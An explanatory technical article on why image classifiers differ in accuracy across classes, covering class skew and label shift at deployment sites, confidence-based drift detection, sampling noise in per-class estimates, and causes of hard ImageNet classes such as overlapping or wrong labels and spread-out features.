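# Class skew and unequal per-class accuracy in image classifiers under distribution shift

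## Per-class accuracy, class mix and drift detection: the ideas and an example

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, called classes. Developers usually summarise its quality as the share of test pictures it labels correctly, but it may be far more accurate on some classes than on others. People also photograph different things in different places, so the same classifier can have quite different overall accuracy in two places even when the pictures are equally sharp.

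Consider a phone app that uses an on-device classifier to identify the species of wild animals in photos. iNaturalist, a platform where people record the plants and animals they see, has a similar feature, whose live suggestions come from a slightly simplified, on-device relative of the website's model (iNaturalist, 2026). Suppose the developers ship one classifier to users in Quebec, who photograph moose and raccoons, and users in New South Wales, who photograph kangaroos and cockatoos. Every phone carries the same frozen classifier, meaning that its weights (the numbers set by training) and its decision rule do not change after release. If the classifier is accurate on kangaroos but not on raccoons, the app works better for the Australian users. Hao, Karayanni and colleagues (2023) emulated this kind of app in *Nazar*, a paper on monitoring models on phones, and called this uneven mix of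 species class skew.

### From a photo to a label

For each photo the classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_k is the logit of class k, the probability of class k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K)),

where K is the number of classes. Say a photo gets a logit of 4 for red fox, 3 for coyote and 0 for snowshoe hare. Softmax gives about 72% for the fox, 27% for the coyote and 1% for the hare, and the app displays "red fox". The highest of these probabilities, here 0.72, is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. People use it as a measure of the classifier's confidence. Had the fox's logit been 7, the MSP would have been 0.98. Neither figure settles whether the animal was a fox.

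### Per-class, balanced and site accuracy

To measure how often the labels are right, a tester needs photos whose species an expert has already identified. The per-class accuracy of class k, written a_k, is the share of images truly of that class that the classifier labels correctly. It is also called recall or sensitivity. A confusion matrix has one row for each true class, showing how often the classifier predicts each possible class. When every row adds up to 100%, the per-class accuracies lie on the diagonal.

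There are two natural ways to summarize the a_k in one number. Balanced accuracy is their plain average, (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_K) / K, in which a rare species counts as much as a common one. Site accuracy is the share of all images at one place or device that the classifier labels correctly, so it weights each class by how common it is there. These weights are the site's class mix, and π_k is the share of class k.

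*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, notes that accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when all classes are equally common. Otherwise they can differ. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) works through a confusion matrix with an accuracy of 0.689 and a balanced accuracy of 0.615. Both figures use the same predictions but weight the classes differently, so the higher accuracy means that this classifier tended to do better on the larger classes.

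A test set with equal numbers of images per class therefore measures balanced accuracy, not accuracy at any particular site. Wildlife cameras almost never photograph species in equal numbers. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, collected images from 546 fixed wildlife cameras and found that the two most common species supplied about 71% of a camera's images on average. They built test sets with equal numbers of images per species, which is sensible for ecologists who care about rare animals. But the owner of a camera cannot tell from a score on such a set what fraction of the camera's pictures will be labelled correctly.

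Pooling all the images from a real site has the opposite problem, because the common classes can hide poor accuracy on a rare one. In *DIALER* (2026), a study of traffic-style video streams, a frozen classifier was 88.8% accurate overall, with 98.4% accuracy on cars but only 53.8% on trucks.

Overall accuracy is also hard to interpret because guessing scores higher when some classes are more common than others. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) considers somebody who ignores the image and guesses each class as often as it occurs. With two equally common classes, this person is right half the time. If one class is nine times as common as the other, that rises to 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). The paper recommends making the class proportions in the test set match those of the population, for example by weighting. That works well for a model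 with one population. The wildlife app has a different population in every region, and no single test set can match them all, so its developers have to keep the per-class figures.

### Class skew and the Zipf distribution

A site has class skew when a few classes make up most of its images. To study the effect at different strengths, researchers need a mix that they can make more or less uneven by turning one dial, and the usual choice is the Zipf distribution. It ranks the classes from commonest to rarest and gives the class of rank r a share proportional to 1/r^α. Dividing by the sum over all K classes makes the shares add up to 1:

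share of rank r = (1/r^α) / (1/1^α + 1/2^α + … + 1/K^α).

When α = 0, every term equals 1 and the mix is uniform. When α = 1, the second class is half as common as the first, and the third is a third as common as the first. For ten classes, the sum at α = 1 is about 2.93, which gives the following shares.

| Rank of the class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at α = 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
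| Share at α = 1 | 34.1% | 17.1% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 22.0% |

The three most common classes thus go from 30% of the images to nearly 63%. The contrast grows with the number of classes. Among 200 classes, the ten most common have 5% of the images at α = 0 and about half at α = 1. This skew is strong but not exaggerated. Jeon and colleagues measured a 71% share for the top two species, which a Zipf mix with α = 1 would reach only at a site with about four species.

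The parameter α determines how steep the shares are, but not which species gets which rank. Quebec and New South Wales could both follow a Zipf distribution with α = 1 and have entirely different animals as their most common species. Hao and colleagues assigned the shares to species at random for each emulated location, so each location had its own most common species.

### Skewed training data and skewed deployment

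Most of the machine-learning literature on "class imbalance" concerns a different problem, unequal numbers of images in the training set. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017) observed in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* that existing image datasets tended to have similar numbers of images in each category, whereas in nature some species are more abundant and easier to photograph. A model that learns from a few dozen photos of one species and many thousands of another will usually do poorly on the first. The remedies change how the model is trained. iNaturalist, for instance, uses at most 1,000 photos per species or other taxon, although users have uploaded more than 400,000 observations of the western honey bee, as iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* explains. In a study of plant photos that AIhub (2025) summarises, evening out the counts improved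 the recognition of rare species but worsened that of common ones.

Class skew here is a property of the place where the classifier is used, and it can occur even when the training data are balanced. The developers of the wildlife app, for example, trained its classifier on roughly equal numbers of photos per species. Per-class accuracy can also vary without a training imbalance. The animal classifier of Hao and colleagues had about 793 training images per class, and its per-class accuracies still varied a good deal. Collecting more photos of the app's rare species would not remove the effect, since no species was short of training photos.

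The two kinds of skew meet when someone retrains a model on a site's own images, because the site's class mix becomes the training mix. At 20 of their cameras, Jeon and colleagues updated a general species-recognition model on all the labelled images so far and tested it on the next period. Average balanced accuracy was 75.8% without updating and 53.2% with it. The researchers attribute the drop to having few images of most species and to changes in animals and backgrounds between periods, so skew is only part of the explanation.

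### Label shift and image degradation

Each image x has a true class y. The distribution of photos at a site depends on how common each class is, P(y), and what images of each class look like, P(x | y). Label shift is a change in P(y) from the training data while P(x | y) stays the same. Image degradation changes P(x | y), for example when fog, blur or a poor camera makes raccoons look different from those in the training set.

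The distinction matters because degradation changes the per-class accuracies a_k of a frozen classifier, while label shift does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove the result for label shift in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The classifier's output depends on the true class only through the image. If photos of raccoons look the same as before, the distribution of predictions for raccoons is also the same, however many raccoons there are. Every row of the confusion matrix therefore stays the same, and so does every a_k. The argument extends to any quantity that a fixed procedure computes from the image, including the MSP. So when site accuracy changes under pure label shift, the change comes entirely from the weights π_k.

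The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls label shift a reasonable assumption when the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) gives the example of dengue. During an outbreak, more patients have the disease, but its symptoms stay the same. The same reasoning applies to animal photos, because the animal causes the photo. *Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture* (2024) uses bird migration as an example, since it changes which species live in an area between winter and spring.

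Real shifts rarely fit pure label shift perfectly. A snowshoe hare is brown in summer and white in winter, which changes P(x | y) within one class. Jeon and colleagues found that vegetation and light at their cameras changed along with the animals. Pure label shift is best seen as the simple case, which isolates the effect of the class mix.

### What a drift detector does

The app's developers cannot compute site accuracy after release, because nobody tells them what the animals really were. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, make the same point about a model for skin lesions, noting that if the true labels were available, nobody would need to predict them. The developers can still compare the incoming data with the training data. A drift detector is a procedure that does this and raises an alarm when the two seem to differ.

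Cobb and Van Looveren describe most drift detectors as working in four steps. The detector selects a window of recent data, reduces each item to a short summary, computes a statistic that compares the recent summaries with those of reference data, and decides whether to raise an alarm, typically by comparing the statistic with a threshold. None of these steps needs labels if the summaries are computed from the images alone.

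The simplest version looks at one photo at a time. It flags the photo if its MSP is at or below a threshold (*Igeood*, 2022). Hao and colleagues chose this method for phones because the classifier computes the probabilities anyway, and they set the threshold at 0.9. At that threshold, the detector flags the photo above with an MSP of 0.72 but not the one with 0.98. The detection rate is the share of images that the detector flags, whether or not anything is wrong with them.

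The rule works to the extent that classifiers are less confident on images that they get wrong or that resemble nothing in the training set. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the MSP as a warning signal for this reason. It also cautions that the probability is a misleading measure of confidence in isolation, and reports the average probability on misclassified images to show this. A low MSP is also ambiguous, because either fog or a clear photo of a species that looks much like another can cause it.

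Detectors that compare whole batches have a related problem. Cobb and Van Looveren mention an animal classifier whose reference data include both day and night pictures. Any batch taken at night differs from that reference set, so a strict comparison raises an alarm every night even though nothing unexpected has happened.

### A two-class example

Suppose the app covers two species, with equal numbers of training photos. The classifier correctly labels 90% of photos of the easy species and 60% of photos of the hard one. An MSP detector flags 20% of the easy species' photos and 60% of the hard species' photos. All the photos are clear, so there is no degradation to detect.

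| | Easy class | Hard class | Both classes equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Detection rate | 20% | 60% | 40% |

The last column is for a test set of 1,000 photos, 500 of each species. The classifier labels 450 easy photos and 300 hard ones correctly, 750 in all, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. The detector flags 100 easy photos and 300 hard ones, or 40% of the total.

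The numbers are invented, but a gap of 30 points is plausible. One classifier in *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) reached 96% accuracy on ships and 79% on cats on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with equal class sizes. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) reports a model with an error of about 24% on average and about 80% on its worst classes.

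In this example, a flag is a poor guide to whether the classifier has mislabelled a photo. The detector flags 300 of the 500 hard photos, but the classifier gets only 200 of the 500 wrong, so at least 100 of the flagged photos are classified correctly. The detector also flags 100 easy photos, and the classifier gets only 50 easy photos wrong, which adds at least 50 more. So even if the detector flagged every error, 150 of the 400 flagged photos would be classified correctly.

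Lipton and colleagues' argument implies that the four per-class figures stay the same at every site under label shift. The two averages in the last column hold only where the species are equally common. A developer can't tell from these averages that they might change, because two species that each had 75% accuracy and a 40% detection rate would produce the same ones.

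## How widely accuracy differs between classes with equal training data

The 30-point gap in the two-class example would not be unusual in a real classifier. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Classes Are Not Equal*, measured per-class accuracy on datasets with equal or nearly equal numbers of training images per class. One of their networks, the widely used ResNet-50, correctly labelled all the test photos of ostriches but only 16% of those of screens.

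### Easy, medium and hard classes

Their main dataset was ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images spread almost evenly across them, and 50 test images per class. They also used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. On each dataset they ranked the classes by one reference network's accuracy and split the ranking into equal thirds, called easy, medium and hard. They used the same thirds for the other networks.

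ResNets scan an image with small learned filters, while ViT-B is a transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP can classify photos "zero-shot", by matching them to class names without any training on ImageNet's labels. Its training texts don't come sorted into ImageNet's classes, so it is not a clean case of equal training data, though Cui and colleagues note that the data collection included rebalancing.

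| Test and model | All classes | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third | Easy minus hard | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (reference) | 77.8% | 93.1% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 33.7 | 16% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 79.4% | 94.1% | 82.6% | 61.5% | 32.6 | 16% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 83.6% | 95.4% | 86.6% | 68.9% | 26.5 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 79.8% | 89.8% | 81.4% | 68.5% | 21.3 | 51% |
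| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 (reference) | 81.7% | 92.2% | 83.2% | 70.1% | 22.1 | 57% |
| ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP ResNet-50 (reference) | 59.8% | 84.3% | 61.8% | 33.4% | 50.9 | 0% |
| ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.3% | 83.6% | 63.1% | 40.3% | 43.3 | 0% |

Every model reached 100% accuracy on its best ImageNet class, and both models tested on CIFAR-100 reached 98% on theirs. ResNet-50's overall accuracy of 77.8% is 15 points below its accuracy on the easiest third of classes and 18 points above its accuracy on the hardest third. Each CLIP model misclassified every test image of at least one class.

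Accuracy also varies widely between classes in narrower tasks. The supplement to *Classes Are Not Equal* reports results on Food101, which has 750 training and 250 test photos of each of 101 dishes. A ResNet-50 trained on it from scratch reached 98.4% on its best dish and 55.2% on its worst. On a dataset with 100 photos of each aircraft variant, the same architecture ranged from 91.2% to 9.0%. The paper also reports that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had per-class accuracies from 99% down to 11% on CIFAR-100 when used as a zero-shot classifier.

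The organisers of the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest on this dataset, had already examined differences in accuracy between classes after the 2014 round. For each class, they took the best accuracy that any entry had achieved in three years, counting an answer as right if the true class was among a model's five guesses. Even by this lenient measure, accuracy averaged 94.6% but was only 59.0% for the worst class, while 121 classes had 100%. Velvet and water bottles were among the hardest classes. Ten years later, the supplement by Cui's team includes velvet and water jugs among its examples of hard classes, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the classes themselves and not in a particular network.

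The gaps are smaller on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes. In *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, Pukowski and Osmani (2025) trained five copies of ResNet-18, a smaller ResNet, and averaged their results. Accuracy was 89% on cats and 95% over all classes. On CIFAR-100, the same procedure gave 95% accuracy on motorcycles and 51% on boys.

### How much of the spread is noise

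All these per-class figures are estimates from a limited number of images. Suppose a classifier would be right on 75% of all possible photos of raccoons, and a tester tries it on 50 of them. By luck, the 50 may be easier or harder than usual. The typical size of the resulting error, called the standard error, is

standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n) = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.061,

where a is the true accuracy and n is the number of test images of the class. So the measured figure is typically about 6 points off, and roughly one class in twenty will be off by more than 12. With 100 images per class, as in CIFAR-100, the standard error is 4.3 points, and with the 1,000 images per class of CIFAR-10 it is 1.4.

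This error can make accuracy appear to differ between classes when it doesn't. If a classifier had a true accuracy of exactly 75% on each of 1,000 classes and was tested on 50 images per class, the binomial distribution of correct answers implies that the worst class would probably score about 54% and the best at least 92%. A report of the best and worst class would show a gap of nearly 40 points between equally easy classes.

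The extremes in the table above go well beyond sampling error. Accuracy on screens is 16%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the class really is hard. The 100% for ostriches is less certain, since a classifier with a true accuracy of 94% would still get all 50 test images right about one time in twenty. The 44-point gap between motorcycles and boys is too large to be chance, because the standard errors are at most 2 points for motorcycles and 5 for boys. Training five networks reduces the variation between training runs but not the sampling error, because all five are tested on the same images.

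A tester can subtract the noise from the overall spread. Write â_k for the measured accuracy of class k, and take the observed variance of these accuracies, which is the sum of their squared distances from their average, divided by K − 1 for K classes. Test noise adds to this variance. On average it adds the mean of the squared standard errors, and the measured accuracies provide an estimate of that:

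true variance ≈ observed variance − average over classes of â_k(1 − â_k)/(n − 1).

The divisor is n − 1 because â_k(1 − â_k) is slightly smaller on average than the true a_k(1 − a_k). The square root of the result is the corrected standard deviation. If the result is negative, the data give no evidence that accuracy differs between classes.

Cui and colleagues do not report a standard deviation for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but the accuracies they give for the top and bottom thirds of classes allow a rough estimate. If class accuracies followed a bell curve, the averages of those thirds would be 2.18 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 33.7 points implies a standard deviation of about 15.5 points, or a variance of 0.024. The average of â_k(1 − â_k) equals the overall accuracy times the overall error, minus the variance, which is 0.778 × 0.222 − 0.024 ≈ 0.149. Dividing by 49 gives a noise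 variance of 0.003. Subtracting that from 0.024 leaves 0.021, a standard deviation of about 14.5 points, so noise adds only about one point to the standard deviation.

Correcting for sampling noise matters much more when the classes have similar accuracies. At 75% overall accuracy and with 50 test images per class, the correction would shrink an observed standard deviation of 7 points to about 3.4.

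### Ranking and measuring on the same images

Comparing the easiest and hardest thirds of classes introduces another error when the same test images are used to rank the classes and to measure the gap. If two classes each have a true accuracy of 75%, but one scores 80% on the test and the other 70%, a researcher who ranks them by these scores will call one easy and the other hard, and report a 10-point gap that is due to chance. Applied to the 1,000 equally easy classes above, this procedure would yield an "easy" third about 13 points more accurate than the "hard" third.

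Cui and colleagues describe no separate set of images for ranking the classes, and the table looks as one would expect if the same images were used for ranking and measurement. In each of the three groups of models, the reference network has the widest gap between the easy and hard thirds, even on CIFAR-100, where it is the more accurate of the two networks. Part of this pattern must have a different cause, because networks truly differ in which classes are hard for them, and a network's own ranking fits it best. The estimates above give an idea of how much is luck. If the ResNet-50 in the table is the reference network, as seems likely, then on fresh images the gap between the same thirds should shrink in proportion to the true share of the variance, 0.021/0.024, from 33.7 points to about 29.

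A tester can split the test set so that luck in ranking the classes doesn't affect the measured gap. With 50 images per class, 25 are used to rank the classes and the other 25 to measure the gap. The tester can then swap the halves and average the two gaps, so that every image contributes to both steps. Although 25 images give only a rough estimate of any one class's accuracy, a third of ImageNet's classes together have more than 8,000 images in each half, so the group averages are precise. Ranking with half the images is less accurate, however, which puts some classes in the wrong group and makes the measured gap slightly too small.

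Ranking the classes with a different network only partly removes the effect of chance if both networks are tested on the same images. Both tend to get the same mislabelled or confusing photos wrong, so a class that ranks low partly because of its test photos will tend to score low in the measurement too.

Pukowski and Osmani avoid the problem by ranking classes on training images instead of test images. For each training image, they take the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and average it over all of training. Classes with low average margins count as hard. The gap in test accuracy between easy and hard classes was 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.5 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gap is smaller than the 21 to 22 points in the table, but the two are hard to compare because Pukowski and Osmani used a different network and their two groups include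 classes of middling difficulty.

### Whether the spread shrinks as accuracy rises

The accuracy gap between classes, in percentage points, generally narrows as overall accuracy rises. From ResNet-50 to ViT-B, overall accuracy on ImageNet rose by 5.8 points and the gap between the easiest and hardest thirds of classes fell by 7.2. Some of this fall comes from the ranking of classes, which favours a wide gap for ResNet-50. Some of it is arithmetic, because accuracies near 100% have little room to differ. The standard deviation of class accuracies cannot exceed √(m(1 − m)), where m is their average. That limit is 41 points at an average of 78% and only 10 points at 99%.

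ViT-B's errors are no more evenly distributed than ResNet-50's, however. ViT-B makes a third fewer errors than ResNet-50 on the easy classes (4.6% against 6.9%) but less than a quarter fewer on the hard ones (31.1% against 40.6%). The hard third of classes accounts for 61% of ResNet-50's errors and 63% of ViT-B's. Correcting for the ranking would strengthen this conclusion, because it would raise ResNet-50's error on the easy classes and lower it on the hard ones.

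A much larger comparison gives a similar result for the spread in class accuracy, though its measure is hard to interpret. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 models on ImageNet and gave each a "class balance" score. The score combines the standard deviation of the class accuracies with the standard deviation of the classes' average confidences, meaning the average probability that the model gives to the true class. The researchers subtract each standard deviation from 1, multiply the results and take the square root, so a higher score means more equal classes.

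The older network AlexNet has 57% accuracy and a class balance score of 0.73. A version of ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy scores 0.75, and the transformer EVA02-B/14, with 88% accuracy, scores 0.83. Across all 326 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and class balance is 0.53, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the models in the same order. Hesse and colleagues call this a strong correlation, but there are many exceptions. For example, ResNet-101 and a version of MnasNet, a small network for phones, both have 77% accuracy but score 0.76 and 0.81.

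Vision-language models such as CLIP are the largest exception. The study compared 24 of them with ordinary supervised models and found lower accuracy (74% against 81%) but a much higher score (0.90 against 0.79). Hesse and colleagues conclude that vision-language models have high class balance, but this may not hold for accuracy, because the score also depends on how much confidence varies between classes. A model whose class accuracies have a standard deviation of 19 points and whose class confidences have one of 23 points has a score of √(0.81 × 0.77) ≈ 0.79. If the confidences became equal across classes and the accuracies did not change, the score would rise to √0.81 = 0.90, so the whole advantage could come from the confidences.

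Results from Cui's team suggest that at least some vision-language models in fact have less equal per-class accuracies. The gap between the best and worst thirds of classes was 51 points for zero-shot CLIP ResNet-50, compared with 34 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The three CLIP averages alone imply a standard deviation of at least 21 points, so the class balance score could be at most 0.89 even if all confidences were the same. Yet Hesse and colleagues report 0.94 for this model, with the same 60% overall accuracy. Either that figure is wrong or the two teams set up the model differently. Until someone publishes the spread of accuracies separately, Cui's thirds are the better evidence of how unequal CLIP's per-class accuracies are.

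### What each summary measure misses

No single number fully describes the spread in accuracy between classes. As a hypothetical example, classifiers A and B are each tested on ten equally common classes, with enough images to make noise negligible.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-class accuracies | nine classes at 90%, one at 40% | five classes at 100%, five at 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
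| Standard deviation | 15 points | 15 points |
| Worst class | 40% | 70% |
| Easier half minus harder half | 10 points | 30 points |
| Median absolute deviation | 0 points | 15 points |

The standard deviation uses every class, and a tester can correct it for noise with the formula above. But it squares the distances from the average, so one very inaccurate class can raise it as much as moderate weakness in half the classes, and A and B have the same standard deviation. The worst class's accuracy differs clearly between A and B, and would matter most to someone who photographs only that class. However, it doesn't describe the other nine classes, and it is the measure most exposed to noise. It also tends to fall as a dataset gains classes, because there are more chances for one to score low by luck.

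The gap between easy and hard groups is steadier because each group's accuracy is averaged over many classes. This averaging makes A look nearly even, since the harder half contains four good classes and only one bad one. The gap also depends on group size. Pukowski and Osmani, for instance, also report the gap between the two best and two worst classes on CIFAR-10, and between the ten best and ten worst on CIFAR-100. Their remaining measure, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the class accuracies from the median class accuracy. It is so insensitive to outliers that it is zero for A, even though A correctly classifies fewer than half of the images in its one weak class.

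All of these measures also leave out class names, so users in Quebec couldn't use them to find out whether a classifier's weak class is the raccoon or the kangaroo.

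## Why some classes are harder: overlapping labels and spread-out features

ResNet-50's least accurate ImageNet class, screen, nearly duplicates another class, monitor. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the dataset's questionable classes, along with laptop and notebook, and sunglass and sunglasses. Splitting photos of the same kind of object between two labels is the simplest way to make a class hard, and more training photos would not help.

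### Two names for one object

Suppose the photos labelled "screen" look just like those labelled "monitor". A classifier's answer depends only on the photo, so it answers "screen" for the same share s of photos in both classes. Its accuracy is then s on screens and at most 1 − s on monitors, so the two accuracies average at most 50%.

When two labels are synonyms, a classifier's errors can fall mostly on one of them. A classifier that gives photos fitting both labels a 51% probability of "monitor" and 49% of "screen" answers "monitor" every time, so it scores 100% on one class and 0% on the other. This may be part of the reason for ResNet-50's 16% accuracy on screens.

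Laptops and notebooks come close to this limit. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on ImageNet's training photos. It labeled 36% of the laptops "laptop" and 45% "notebook". For the notebooks, the figures were 17% and 66%. OpenCLIP distinguished the classes somewhat, but its accuracies on them, 36% and 66%, add up to only 102%.

### Photos with several correct labels

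ImageNet gives each photo one label, even if the photo shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the 50,000 validation photos, which researchers normally use for testing. They gathered candidate labels from several models and, where the models' predictions differed from the original label, asked five people whether each candidate object was in the photo. Under the new labels, called ReaL, a prediction counts as correct if it matches any accepted label. About 29% of the relabelled photos contained several objects or an object with more than one ImageNet name.

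To measure how much having only one label per photo limits accuracy on each class, the researchers imagined an "unbiased oracle" that knows every valid label of a photo and picks one at random. If a photo shows a desktop computer, a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the oracle has a one in four chance of matching the original label. Its accuracy on desktop computers is only 30%, because 87% of those photos also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. Even excluding closely related animal species, which people often mislabel, the oracle's accuracy is below 90% on 253 classes.

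Real classifiers can beat the oracle. For example, two of the strongest models at the time scored 71% on desktop computers. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to bias in the labelling, which lets a model guess which of several valid labels the dataset uses. A web search for "desktop computer" may return photos of the whole machine, while a search for "keyboard" may return close-ups. A classifier can learn these patterns from the training photos, but they may not hold for photos people take with their phones.

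ReaL also allows a direct test of how much the labels matter, because it changes the labels used for scoring but not the classifier. When Cui and colleagues rescored their ImageNet results with it, the accuracy of the worst class rose from 16% to 45%. Single labels therefore explain much of the worst class's low accuracy, but the worst class was still 55 points behind the best. The rescoring could also understate the effect of single labels, because the classifier was also trained on them.

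### Wrong labels

Some ImageNet labels are wrong. The dataset's creators searched the web for each class name and asked crowd workers to confirm that the object was in the photo, without showing them alternative labels. Kisel and colleagues had an expert check four classes from the weasel family in the validation set. The share of correct labels was 68% for minks, 44% for weasels, 32% for polecats and 2% for black-footed ferrets. Of the 50 images labeled "black-footed ferret", 40 showed domestic ferrets, which have no ImageNet class of their own.

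A zoologist who named every animal correctly would therefore score 2% on black-footed ferrets. A classifier that learned the same mistakes from the training photos could score much higher, so accuracy on this class mostly measures agreement with the dataset's labels.

Kisel and colleagues identified 151 classes that overlap with other classes or often appear in the same photos as them. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 73.5% on these and 86.6% on the rest. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the classes, because they began their search with classes on which another model had made many errors. Even the full gap explains only a limited part of the errors, since raising the 151 classes to the level of the others would lift overall accuracy by two points, from 84.6% to 86.6%.

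Models that match photos to class names can also fail because a name is ambiguous. In ImageNet, "sorrel" refers to a horse colour, but it is also the name of a plant. With the same weights, OpenCLIP's accuracy on the class was 0% with the original name and 98% with "common sorrel horse". An accuracy of zero, like that of CLIP's worst classes, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model cannot recognise the object.

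### How spread-out features lead to errors

Many hard classes have no synonym, but their photos vary widely. For example, Cui and colleagues note in their supplement that velvet can appear as a bag, a dress or a coat for a dog, whereas ostriches usually appear in simple scenes. We can see how this variety affects accuracy by dividing the network into two parts. The encoder turns a photo into a list of numbers called features, and the final layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of them. The photos of one class form a cloud of points in feature space.

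Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, analyse a simple version with two classes whose clouds follow a bell curve in every direction. Let y = +1 stand for raccoons and y = −1 for kangaroos. The model has three ingredients:

- θ* is the centre of the raccoon cloud, and −θ* is the centre of the kangaroo cloud.
- Σ_y is the covariance matrix of class y, which describes how far its features vary around the centre and in which directions.
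- θ̂ is the list of weights in the classifier, which answers "raccoon" if the weighted sum of the features is positive and "kangaroo" if it is negative.

The share of photos of class y that the classifier gets wrong is

error of class y = Q(⟨θ̂, θ*⟩ / ‖Σ_y^{1/2} θ̂‖).

The numerator is the sum of each weight times the matching coordinate of θ*. This is the average weighted sum for raccoons, and the average for kangaroos is its negative, so it measures how far the centre of either class lies on the correct side of zero. The denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted sum within class y, so the fraction is the number of standard deviations between the centre of the class and zero, where the answer changes. Q(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve exceeds t, which is 50% at t = 0, 16% at t = 1 and 2% at t = 2.

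Only the denominator differs between the classes. Suppose two uncorrelated features each have a variance of 1 for kangaroos and 4 for raccoons, and θ* = θ̂ = (1, 1). The numerator is then 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 for both classes.

| | Kangaroos | Raccoons |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the weighted sum | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Numerator divided by standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.71 |
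| Error | 7.9% | 24.0% |

The raccoons' error is three times the kangaroos', although both classes' centres are equally far from the boundary. Variation within a class affects its error only if it changes the weighted sum. If raccoon photos varied widely in the difference between the two features but no more than kangaroo photos in their sum, the raccoons' error would also be 7.9%.

Adjusting the final layer can shift these errors between classes, but it can't remove the overlap that causes them. If the classifier answers "raccoon" whenever the weighted sum exceeds −2/3 instead of 0, both classes have an error rate of 17.3%, but the average error rate rises from 15.9% to 17.3%.

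In practice the weights come from training on both classes, so a change in one class can affect the other. Kaushik and colleagues derived the errors for this case and checked them in simulations with 500 features and 1,000 training examples, split about evenly between the classes. When they increased all the variances of one class, its error rose steeply, and the other class's error rose somewhat too. In a second simulation, they varied the proportion of one class's features that had high variance. The accuracy gap was smallest when both classes had the same proportion, but both classes were most accurate when that class had no high-variance features.

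### Spread in eleven pretrained encoders

These simulations vary the spread directly but use artificial data. To see whether real features behave similarly, Kaushik and colleagues examined 11 encoders pretrained on ImageNet, including ResNets and transformers. For each class, they computed the covariance matrix of the features and its eigenvalues, which are the variances along perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest form the class's spectrum, and they call differences between the spectra of classes "spectral imbalance".

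The curve a·i^(−b) approximates each spectrum, where i is the position in the list, a sets the overall size of the variances and b sets how fast they fall. Classes with a larger a tended to be less accurate, while b mattered little. The correlation between a and class accuracy averaged −0.68 across the encoders, so a accounts for a bit less than half of the variance in class accuracy. Part of this correlation may be due to chance in the choice of test photos, because the spectra and accuracies appear to be measured on the same 50 validation photos per class. A few odd photos in a class would both increase its spread and lower its accuracy.

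Another comparison avoids this problem. For each encoder, the researchers ranked the classes by a measure of their spread in the training photos and divided the 100th value by the first. This ratio correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy gap between the encoder's 100 best and 100 worst classes. With only 11 encoders, though, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.97.

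Wrong labels can also spread out a class's features. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class contains house cats, small wild cats and tigers, and OpenCLIP labelled 24% of its training photos as tigers. A correlation between spread and accuracy therefore doesn't separate the effect of spread from the effect of wrong labels. Kaushik and colleagues call spectral imbalance one of possibly several factors, and leave open how training produces it.

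*Geometric Origins of Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, on several balanced datasets, classes with more complex shapes in feature space also have lower accuracy. Its measures of complexity include curvature, the number of holes and intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which photos of a class can vary. *Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that the number of examples needed to learn a class grows exponentially with its intrinsic dimension. If covering each independent kind of variation takes ten examples, a class with two kinds needs about 100 examples and one with five needs about 100,000. Equal numbers of training photos can therefore cover one class well and another thinly.

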